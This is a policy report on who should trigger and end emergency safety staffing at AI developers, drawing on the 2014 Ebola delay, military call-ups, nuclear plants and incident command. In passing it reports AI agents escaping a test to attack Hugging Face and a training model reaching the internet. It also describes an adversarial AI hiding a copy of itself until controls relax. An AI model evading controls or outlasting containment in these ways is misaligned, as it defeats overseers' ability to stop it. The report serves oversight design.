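A slow decision can waste an early warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach more than five hours after the first security alert. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That reviewer only had to look into one training run, whereas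 whoever activates the plan needs the authority to move staff who report to other managers.

### The candidates compared

The ideal decision-maker would hear of a danger at once, understand the evidence, have no reason to ignore it, and answer to someone for the result. None of the candidates in the table meets all four conditions, though the ratings are rough.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Information | Incentive | Accountability |
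|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Hours to days | Sees every cost, but depends on staff for warnings | Takes the blame for a late model | Answers to the board |
| Head of security or safety | Hours | Knows the danger well, other teams' work less well | Gains staff from a surge that other teams pay for | Answers to the chief executive |
| Any employee with a right to stop work | Minutes | Sees one part of the danger first-hand | May fear for their job | Explains the stop afterwards |
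| Board committee or trust | Days to weeks | Mostly what managers report | Has less at stake in launch dates | Has legal duties that few people can enforce |
| Outside evaluator | Weeks | Deep, where the company grants access | Needs the company's goodwill | Risks its reputation |
| Regulator | Days in a public emergency, otherwise months | Mostly what companies disclose | Public safety, mixed with politics | Answers to courts and elected officials |
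| Automatic rule | Seconds to minutes | Only what it measures | None, though people can game it | Falls on whoever wrote the rule |

The chief executive is a natural choice to activate a large surge because they can reassign anyone in the company. But they rely on others to report bad news, and responding to it may disrupt a schedule they approved, so they may act too late. A head of security is more likely to activate the plan too readily. However, Anthropic's security team started the spring surge, and nothing that came out later suggests that it exaggerated the danger.

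Governments can move quickly once a danger is public. The US order suspending Fable 5 took only days, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers apply to models, so the company would still have to decide which staff should do the repairs. Outside evaluators have even less power. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November agreements with four of them cover access and publication, not authority over staff.

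The person responsible for declaring that a trigger has occurred may have a reason not to declare it. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its own old policy had this problem. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A chief executive who both judges whether the trigger has occurred and pays for the surge has the same incentive. If the head of safety declares the trigger and the chief executive decides how to respond, there is at least a record of any refusal to act.

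### Who holds these powers now

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions on risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The Trust has some ways to check what managers tell it. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it has received regular briefings.

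Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. In February, the company internally released a revised procedure that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff with ordinary clearance can also read the Risk Reports without redactions, as GovAI notes, so they can compare the official assessment with what they see at work.

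These powers let people question an assessment or report a broken rule. Only the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to oversee resources comes close to a power over staffing. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Either commitment would have given the board a clearer role in deciding when safety work needs more people.

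At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews tests and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who can overrule it. OpenAI consolidated its safety governance under this group in 2025 and gave the group's leaders one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in fresh judgement, but a chair who will soon return to an ordinary job may hesitate to confront the executives who decide what that job will be.

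The Safety and Security Committee ranks above the executives. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's agreement with the two state attorneys general, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's Trust has no published power this strong.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The model stays where it is by default, so anyone who wants to proceed has to make the case for it. The post is less clear about who decides. It says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but doesn't specify which decisions the group must see. The formal rules may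 also have changed, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Having so many candidates may explain why the Future of Life Institute could not tell which of Google DeepMind's bodies can overrule the executives. A plan needs to give one person's name and telephone number so that an engineer who finds an intruder at night knows whom to call.

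### The delay over Ebola in 2014

The World Health Organization's response to Ebola shows how long a decision can take when one person has to make it and face the political consequences. Only WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency. The director-general must first consult a committee of experts, but also chooses when to convene it.

WHO announced an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. About a week later Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, called the epidemic unprecedented, and in late June it warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, convened the expert committee on 6 August. The experts met for two days and agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August. More than 900 people had died by then, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

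The experts took two days to reach a view, but nobody had formally asked for one in the previous four and a half months. In internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015, WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. They had some reason to worry, because about a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans and other restrictions that WHO had not recommended. WHO had also been accused of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic.

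An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, published its review in July 2015 and judged the delay unjustifiable. Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings, but senior leaders did not receive them or did not recognise how serious they were. The panel found that the director-general and her staff had failed to take independent and courageous decisions in the early months. It recommended a $100 million contingency fund and an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could call for help before conditions justified a full emergency.

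Nobody knows how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, since a declaration does not by itself send doctors. The case still supports two rules for a surge plan. Someone other than the chief executive should be able to convene the people who assess the danger, and the plan should include a step small enough to take without a political fight. WHO's members accepted only part of this reasoning. When they amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they added a level above the existing emergency, for pandemics, but not one below it.

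### Different rules for starting and ending

There is a case for letting junior staff start the small first stage of a surge, because it costs less than the second. On the figures used earlier for choosing a trigger, the first stage is worth starting when the probability of real danger is above 2 per cent, while the second needs 18 per cent. A duty officer who has seen one strange connection may have enough evidence to start the first stage, but the second needs someone who can weigh the evidence against the consequences of delaying a model.

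The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose two people judge independently, and each recognises a real danger 80 per cent of the time and mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Real dangers acted on | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two people may act | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

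Letting either of two people activate the plan alone suits a cheap first stage, because the company misses few dangers and each extra false alarm costs little. Requiring both to agree suits an expensive stage, provided the first stage is already under way. The two rules would differ less in practice, because colleagues who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes.

Ending a surge also requires both people to agree. If each would wrongly declare the danger over 10 per cent of the time, requiring both cuts the error to 1 per cent. When the danger has passed, they will agree that it has only 64 per cent of the time; otherwise, the surge will continue until the next review. A three-month surge with a total cost of 1 unit costs less than 0.1 units a week, while ending it too soon could allow much of the 10-unit loss it was meant to prevent.

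One of the two should be someone whose own work is not disrupted by the surge. A head of product with a frozen launch will find reasons to think the danger has passed. A head of security has the opposite incentive, because ending the surge means giving back borrowed staff. A board committee has neither incentive, and although it is slow to act, that matters much less when ending a surge than when starting one. The table adds these rules to the invented firm's plan.

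| Step | Who may start it | What must happen next | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one training run or evaluation | Any technical employee | A senior engineer confirms the stop within an hour, or work resumes | A reviewer from outside the project |
| Move the first 20 people of stage 1 | The security duty officer | The head of security extends the move within 72 hours, or it lapses | The head of security |
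| Complete stage 1 | The head of security | The chief executive hears the same day | The head of security and the board's safety committee together |
| Stage 2 | The chief executive or a named deputy | The board hears the same day | The head of security and the board's safety committee together |

### Pauses led by staff and by leaders

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for halting training in a hypothetical project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run at once, needing only a point of contact to carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns as the point of contact and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

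The longer the pause, the more senior the approval it would need. The employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Only the board could extend the pause or resume training. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing posed no intolerable risk.

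Leaders would have their own power to order a halt, because they may be the first to hear of dangers that engineers cannot see. Hastings-Woodhouse's example is a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. A company's chief executive might similarly hear from an intelligence agency that someone is about to steal the model weights.

Her precedents come from ordinary workplaces. Toyota's production workers can pull a cord to stop the line, many construction firms let workers refuse a dangerous task, and airlines train junior crew to challenge a captain. These examples support a right to stop work, but they offer less support for letting a junior employee reassign other people, which none of them involves. A government project would have no domestic competitor, so its board could approve a long pause more easily than a company's board could.

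### Abuse, false alarms and absent executives

An employee with the power to stop work could misuse it to sabotage the company or slow down research they oppose. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which another team would promptly review. That would prevent some abuse, but it might fail if a model became dangerous within minutes. She prefers letting staff stop work immediately, with senior approval required for any pause longer than an hour.

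An intruder might also trigger a surge to exploit the confusion and the new accounts. The hypothetical firm can guard against this by limiting what the duty officer may do alone. The officer could revoke access, block traffic and call people in, but only the head of security could grant new permissions. A false alarm would then make the firm's systems harder to enter for a few days.

False alarms could become very common if many people can activate the plan. Suppose each of the invented firm's 1,000 technical employees stops a run by mistake once in ten years. That makes 100 mistaken stops a year. If each stop lasts an hour, a model that trains all year loses about 1 per cent of its training time, plus the time needed to restart. If each mistake instead moved 20 people for 72 hours, some group of 20 would be away from its normal work for 300 days a year. So everyone can be allowed to stop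 a run, but only a few duty officers should be able to move people.

At Toyota, pulling the cord calls a team leader, and the line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, giving the leader time to fix the fault and cancel the stop. Workers can therefore report small doubts without halting the factory. A developer might have time for a similar check after a doubtful test result, but not while a model is attacking another company's servers.

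Executives could also come to treat the danger as someone else's responsibility. If a duty officer can start a surge, a chief executive may ignore the subject until stage 2 becomes unavoidable. The invented firm could require the chief executive or the deputy to answer a request for stage 2 within 24 hours. If neither does, the stage begins. If one of them refuses, the refusal goes to the board in writing with the evidence attached. Starting an expensive stage by default is risky, but waiting for two unresponsive executives during an emergency is probably worse.

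The people who decide whether to activate the plan must first receive the request. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. CRITIC messages automatically took precedence over other traffic. In its first year, the system cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA review. A developer's equivalent might be a single number that rings the chief executive's phone at any hour.

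Employees who disagree with a refusal to activate the plan need a way to contest it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements, ideally with no member from the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a representative speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous and appeal the result. Such a panel would be too slow to start a surge, but it could reopen a decision not to start one.

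### Circuit-breakers for accidents, escalation for attacks

Some dangers develop too fast for any of these people to respond to. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different controls for accidental and adversarial loss of control over AI. In an accident, systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely, and separating them stops the trouble. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to people's responses.

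Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents. Engineers set a limit in advance, the system disconnects when it passes the limit, and people investigate before they reconnect it. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. An AI developer could automatically shut down agents that exceed a set rate of actions, or make them wait for a person's approval. Gruetzemacher wants the system to disconnect by default if the circuit-breaker fails, and to restart in a restricted mode for diagnosis.

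Adversarial incidents require escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe measures. A team might isolate one system, then cut off a network, then shut down a data centre, with more senior approval at each step. Each measure stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. An AI that expects the controls to relax could hide a copy of itself and wait, so lifting them too early could let the incident start again. Gruetzemacher writes about rogue AI, but a human thief can also wait for controls to relax.

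He thinks the most severe measures, such as shutting down national power supplies, generally shouldn't be automatic, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale at the invented firm. It can isolate a cluster automatically, since that loses only a few hours of work, but a person must decide whether to start stage 2, which delays the next model by up to three months.

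It is hard to tell an accident from a deliberate attack while it is happening. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a badly contained test, which looks like an accident, but they also coordinated with each other and attacked on purpose. Responders could not have determined which it was in the first hour, but they would not have needed to. A company can disconnect automatically in both cases and then assume it has an adversary until someone shows otherwise, although this slows the restart after every accident.

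Automatic rules can also change the behavior they are meant to control. China introduced a circuit-breaker for its stock markets on 4 January 2016, and regulators suspended it after it closed the markets early on two of its first four days. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the circuit-breaker stopped trading. At an AI developer, a product team that sees a workload ratio approaching its limit might rush a launch before the freeze.

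### The dismissals at OpenAI

Giving staff the right to raise an alarm achieves little if they expect to lose their jobs for using it, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, matters for every surge plan that relies on employees. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak, the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

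OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It said it generally keeps employment matters private and gave no details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations.

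The three former employees published a letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, and each gave a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
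- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

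Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers say in the letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the former employees may not know everything or may have left things out. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule and also be unwelcome for other reasons. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is inclined to doubt the company, partly because Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee, says it dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. But thezvi accepts that a company may be unable to publish good reasons for a dismissal.

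The dismissals may discourage other staff from reporting concerns whichever account is correct, because colleagues cannot see which conduct led to them. Suppose five people notice a warning sign and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance, that figure falls to 56 per cent. If only one person notices the sign, as may happen with an obscure fault, the chance of a report falls from 30 to 15 per cent.

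A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone with authority inside the company, but not when they tell an outside evaluator. Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy concerns violations of its own framework, so it may offer less protection to someone who warns of a growing danger when no one is violating it.

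A surge plan should therefore state in writing whom responders may talk to outside the company and what they may share. The three former employees asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. The plan could also require the board's safety committee to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has raised an alarm in the past year. The review could be confidential, so the company would not have to publish private details, and the company could still dismiss someone who had mishandled secrets. OpenAI's statement mentions an internal investigation but no review by the committee.

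Wang's account gives the hypothetical firm another reason to let newcomers' access expire automatically. Automatic expiry makes newcomers less likely to break a rule by accident and leaves managers with one less pretext for dismissing someone who has become inconvenient.

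## Nuclear plants, armed forces and companies compared

An AI developer can state in writing who may activate its surge plan, but it cannot force anyone to take part. An engineer who dislikes a new assignment can resign, and a rival will probably hire her. An army can imprison a soldier who refuses. If military surges work mainly because of that power, a company can learn little from them. Privately owned nuclear plants offer a way to check whether surges can work without it. Their staff can also resign, yet the plants must bring in extra specialists within about 90 minutes at any hour.

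### How the United States calls up reservists

An army has two advantages over a company. Soldiers have a legal duty to obey, so a US reservist who ignores a lawful order to report can face a court-martial. The government also pays people to be ready for work that may never come. Full-time soldiers spend much of peacetime training, and most reservists train for about one weekend a month and two weeks a year while holding civilian jobs.

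Even so, nobody can call up every reservist at will. Congress has divided the power to call up reservists without their consent into steps, most of them set out in *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code. The row on planned missions follows the 2020 edition of the Code.

| Situation | Most people at one time | Longest service |
|---|---|---|
| Any time; the National Guard also needs the state governor's consent | No stated limit | 15 days a year |
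| A planned mission whose cost is already in the defense budget | 60,000 | 365 days |
| The president decides that the active forces need help, without declaring an emergency | 200,000, of whom at most 30,000 no longer train with a unit | 365 days |
| The president declares a national emergency | 1,000,000 | 24 months |
| Congress declares war or a national emergency | No stated limit | The war or emergency, plus six months |

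Decisions to use the largest powers must be the most public. The U.S. Code requires a president who uses the power to call up as many as 200,000 reservists to send Congress a written report within 24 hours. Since December 2023, the secretary of defense has also been able to use part of that power for a significant cyber incident without waiting for the president.

Small powers tend to grow. The 200,000-person power covered 50,000 people for 90 days when Congress created it in 1976, and Congress has since quadrupled both limits. A company that lets its head of security move 100 people should expect similar pressure to expand that power, because stretching an existing power is easier than asking for a larger one.

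A military call-up can be slow even though people have a legal duty to obey it. For overseas operations, a 2008 law calls for at least 30 days' notice and preferably 90, though the secretary of defense can shorten it. The invented firm has no power to punish anyone, yet it plans to move 100 people in a week. It can do so because they already work there and don't have to be taken from another employer.

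An order also cannot supply skills or equipment. The US Army War College's *The Myths of Army Expansibility* (2014) describes how the army shrank from 8 million soldiers in 1945 to 591,000 in 1950, when the Korean War began. The first American ground unit to fight there, about 540 soldiers, obeyed its orders but carried anti-tank weapons that could not stop most North Korean tanks.

It also matters whether an army moves people individually or in whole units. During the Vietnam War, the US Army rotated soldiers individually on one-year tours and drew replacements from units elsewhere, which the US Army War College says badly disrupted those units. Under the law on reserves, the services should now call up members of a unit together where practicable. An AI developer faces the same choice. Taking two engineers from each of 50 teams may slow 50 projects, whereas taking ten whole teams of ten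 stops ten projects and leaves the rest alone. Members of a whole team also already know how to work together.

### Armies built to expand

In 1820 the House of Representatives asked the secretary of war, John C. Calhoun, for a plan to cut the army to 6,000 soldiers. He proposed a small army that could grow quickly. His aim, quoted in Classics of Strategy's *John C. Calhoun, Report on the Reduction of the Army (1820)*, was that at the start of a war there should be "nothing either to new model or to create".

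Calhoun reasoned that a country can recruit soldiers quickly but needs years to produce experienced officers. He therefore wanted to keep every company and all its officers but halve the soldiers in each. The army would have 6,316 soldiers in peacetime and could grow to 11,588 without adding an officer or a company, or to more than 19,000 with 288 extra officers. A core of experienced leaders like this is called a cadre.

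Opponents objected that officers cost far more than soldiers, so keeping every officer was a poor way to save money. Congress cut the army to 6,183 soldiers by abolishing regiments and dismissing officers, the reverse of what Calhoun had recommended.

General Emory Upton revived the idea after the Civil War. *Toward a Post World War I Military Policy* (Fisher, 1973) describes Upton's plan for a regular army of 25,000, in which a company would grow from 3 officers and 54 men to 5 officers and 242 men. Each officer would then lead about 48 men instead of 18. Congress rejected a bill based on his ideas.

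John McAuley Palmer, a staff officer who had learned Upton's theory at the military academy, later tried to work out the scheme in detail and found that it failed. Any core small enough for Americans and Congress to accept in peacetime would have to expand at an absurd rate to produce an army large enough for a great war.

During the First World War, the US Army reached more than 3 million people by late 1918. Upton's companies would have grown to about 4.5 times their peacetime size. At that ratio, his 25,000 regulars would have become roughly 112,000, and reaching 3 million would have required a peacetime army of about 670,000.

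Palmer's objection has little force for the invented firm, which plans only to double its safety and security staff, from 300 to 600. If a crisis required 1,500 people, the firm would have to either employ 750 specialists in normal times, a quarter of its whole staff, or expand fivefold, which its mentors could not handle.

Palmer preferred a regular army at full strength that could fight at once while citizen soldiers mobilised. Congress adopted much of his approach in 1920 but then cut the army, and training sites for the reserves closed. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a fully staffed response team, with product engineers trained as a reserve. This costs less than keeping spare senior specialists in every team, but it depends on executives continuing to pay for the training in quiet years.

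A cadre also has to be drawn from existing units. The US Army War College found that taking experienced people from one division to start another created problems, and that past expansions relied on the draft and on a training system that the army has since reduced. If the invented firm took its best model testers to lead new security teams, it would weaken testing just when it suspected a danger. Calhoun's design avoids this by adding newcomers to existing teams.

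### The timetables of 1914

Germany's mobilisation in 1914 is a well-known warning against detailed plans. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, so it planned to send most of its army west and defeat France before Russia was ready. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (translation from German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*). The order contained little else because the plans already covered the details.

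Later that day Wilhelm heard, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Germany had scheduled about 11,000 trains, and in 1913 its planners had stopped updating a separate plan for fighting only Russia. According to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*, Wilhelm still ordered a halt to the mobilisation against France, but Moltke soon reversed that order.

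Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. HistoryNet reports that General Staab, who had run the army's railways, was so insulted by Moltke's answer that he published a book in 1925 arguing that he could have moved four armies in ten days. But Staab was defending his department's reputation, and by then nobody could test his claim.

Historians disagree about how far mobilisation plans caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) summarises his view that the plans largely took decisions away from politicians once the mobilisation orders had gone out. *The First World War*, a history centred on the Habsburg monarchy, also stresses that one country's mobilisation automatically led to another's.

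In *War Planning*, Hamilton rejects the idea that leaders followed a final and binding plan. In his account, a small group in each country chose war for strategic reasons, and planners often made major changes at the last minute. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the continental powers gave so little thought to what a settlement might contain. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement, which would make the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction.

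If Hamilton and Copeland are right, more flexible timetables would probably not have prevented the war, though they might have given Wilhelm an alternative when he asked for one. A plan can limit even leaders who choose freely, because in a crisis they can choose only among the options already prepared.

Improvising also went badly. Austria-Hungary broke off its attack on Serbia to move troops against Russia, then lost a third of its forces in a mismanaged offensive. Hamilton notes that Germany had not planned what to do if its attack on France failed. In Italy, secrecy and the death of a key decision-maker left two groups of leaders preparing to carry out different plans.

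A surge plan can avoid the German problem if each measure is useful without the others. The invented firm should be able to revoke access without freezing product launches, and to freeze launches without delaying the next model. It should also decide beforehand what to do if stage 2 fails, and make sure several people know the whole plan.

The comparison is limited because mobilisation in 1914 frightened other countries into mobilising, whereas a surge in safety work at one AI developer does not threaten its rivals. They may even welcome the delay to its next model. The National Interest's *The Great War* says Barbara Tuchman's version of the belief that timetables cause wars was mistaken but had considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

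### Emergency classes at nuclear plants

Companies with shareholders own most US nuclear plants, and the plants' staff have no military duty to obey orders. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to have an emergency plan based on four classes of emergency. Each class has emergency action levels, which are observations that require the plant to declare that class of emergency.

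Many of these levels concern the three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. A plant declares an Alert when it loses or nearly loses either of the first two barriers, and a Site Area Emergency when it loses or nearly loses any two. It declares a General Emergency when it has lost two barriers and has lost, or may lose, the third.

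The table follows an invented accident at a plant with typical action levels.

| Time | What operators observe | Class | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | For 15 minutes, the cooling system has been losing more than 10 gallons a minute from an unknown leak | Notification of Unusual Event | The plant warns state and local officials |
| 03:10 | The leak grows and emergency cooling starts automatically | Alert | Extra staff come in |
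| 05:00 | Temperatures above the core suggest that the fuel may be overheating | Site Area Emergency | The plant accounts for everyone on site; managers run the response from a centre farther away |
| 06:20 | The fuel is damaged and pressure threatens the containment building | General Emergency | The plant recommends that officials evacuate or shelter people nearby |

The plant has 15 minutes to declare each class after the evidence is available, then another 15 to notify state and local officials. It must also tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration. Federal guidance since 2019 suggests that extra staff arrive in two groups, 60 and 90 minutes after an Alert. In the example, engineers, radiation specialists and repair crews should therefore all be in place by 04:55, five minutes before the accident gets worse.

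When an emergency begins overnight at a nuclear plant, the shift manager in the control room decides how to respond. Federal guidance requires someone on every shift to have the authority to start emergency measures "immediately and unilaterally". That person hands over command when a more senior manager arrives. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if protecting the public requires it.

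A nuclear plant's licence requires it to follow its emergency plan, much as rank requires soldiers to follow orders. The plant cannot weaken the plan without the NRC's approval. If the NRC finds serious gaps in emergency preparedness and the owner does not fix them within four months, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down. Inspectors also watch a full exercise every two years and track how often staff classify emergencies and notify officials correctly and on time. A plant that falls below 90 per cent gets closer scrutiny.

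These rules make the owner responsible for having enough people answer an emergency call, and an engineer who ignores a call at night does not face prison under them. Owners assign several people to each emergency position, rotate them through duty weeks and make the duty part of their jobs. A company can lose one engineer and still meet its obligation, so it does not need the power to stop her from resigning.

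No US nuclear plant has declared a General Emergency since the four classes came into use, so the plants have had little chance to show that the system works in a severe accident. Drills are weaker evidence, because staff usually know that the reactor is safe.

Some dangers pass or get worse before help arrives. In a smaller emergency in March 1990, a truck hit a support for a power line at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a reactor shut down for refuelling lost the power it needed for cooling. Staff declared a Site Area Emergency about 20 minutes later and restored emergency power after 36 minutes. The people already on shift had to solve the problem, as the staff on shift at an AI developer would if someone were copying model weights.

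### Command by agreement

Unlike a nuclear plant, which has a single owner, a wildfire often involves agencies that have no authority over each other. In the autumn of 1970, fires burned across southern California for 13 days and killed 16 people. City, county, state and federal crews used different terms and radio frequencies, and each followed its own chain of command. Their agencies spent the next few years designing the Incident Command System, which the federal government made part of a national standard in 2004.

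Under this system, the first qualified person to arrive takes command, whatever their rank in their own agency. At a small fire, that person may handle everything. As the fire grows, the commander appoints people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance, but only as each role is needed. Each person reports to only one supervisor, and each supervisor usually oversees three to seven people, ideally about five.

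When an outside team takes over the response to a large forest fire, the local land manager signs a letter that delegates authority to the team's commander and sets objectives and limits. The firefighters' own agencies still employ, pay and discipline them, and can recall them. If several agencies have legal responsibility for the area, their commanders agree on one set of objectives.

The invented firm could use the same ratio to organise its newcomers. The 300 newcomers would form 60 teams of five, each with a leader. The team leaders would need 12 supervisors, who would report to three section heads and one commander, for a total of 76 leaders. The 60 team leaders could also be the mentors, since 300 newcomers need at least 60 mentors. The other 16 leaders could be experienced managers from outside security.

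Google already uses a version of the system for software outages, so it can work inside a technology company. An AI developer's chief executive could sign a letter of delegation before any crisis, naming the commander for each stage and listing the teams that must supply people. The commander then wouldn't have to negotiate with the head of product over each engineer.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied urban search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters and concluded that the system works best when responders already know one another and face familiar tasks, and less well when many untrained people and organisations arrive to help. A surge at an AI developer would probably have features of both situations. The staff would share an employer, but most of the newcomers would be strangers to the security team, and the danger might be unlike anything they had practised for.

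### What an AI company can order

A US company can usually change an employee's duties at short notice, so Anthropic and OpenAI could move staff in 2026 without any new law. Some foreign employees are an exception because their visas tie them to a particular job. But most employees can also leave at short notice, and US courts will not order them to stay. California, where both companies are headquartered, enforces almost no agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor.

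The 2023 essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* describes what this means for a company that plans to pause when its next model looks too dangerous. Researchers who do not believe in the danger may leave for a rival, and others may stay but follow safety procedures only on paper. If staff do not know what they will do during a pause, they may fear for their jobs and press managers not to begin one.

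Managers must also decide what staff should do during a pause. They can tell people to stop all work, which is demoralising, or let them find their own tasks, in which case some may carry on making models more capable. They can also assign new work, but this takes time they need for dealing with the danger. If the surge plan already lists tasks for newcomers, a researcher whose training run has stopped could start on one the same morning.

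The essay also argues that such a project needs an owner whom the chief executive clearly backs, and that careful organisation succeeds only if it is among a company's top three priorities. The writer admits that this ranking rests on personal experience, but it suggests a simple check for a surge plan. If the commander asks for 20 engineers and the head of product refuses, staff will soon learn whether the chief executive supports the commander.

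The invented firm can estimate how many people it might lose. If 1 per cent of its staff normally leave each month, about 9 of the 300 reassigned people will leave during a three-month surge. If the new work doubles that rate, about 18 will leave, more than the 15 departures its plan accepts. Paying $50,000 to each reassigned person who stays until the end would cost at most $15 million, compared with the $40 million the firm expects to lose for each month its next model is late.

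Money may not keep a researcher who wants to work on the newest models. A guaranteed return to her old project might work better. US law gives reservists a similar guarantee by requiring most civilian employers to take them back after their service.

### China's state-led system

China treats AI emergencies as a matter for the state as well as the company. Zhang and colleagues explain that its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, which run from preventing and preparing for emergencies, through watching for them and issuing warnings, to the rescue effort and finally rebuilding. A national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines it updated in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

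The Chinese state can direct many organisations at once and requisition property in an emergency. In early 2020 it sent more than 40,000 health workers to Hubei, the province where COVID-19 was first identified. No American AI developer could call on specialists from all its competitors in this way.

A system that moves people quickly on orders from the top can still start late if local officials need permission to report the danger. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan, Hubei's capital, said on state television that he could release information about the outbreak only after higher authorities had approved it.

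China has also done less to prepare for AI emergencies than its plans for other disasters might suggest. Zhang and colleagues consider its measures to reduce catastrophic risks beforehand underdeveloped, and they want regulators to require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. That was a smaller case, and keeping software out of government systems is much easier than organising hundreds of specialists to repair it.

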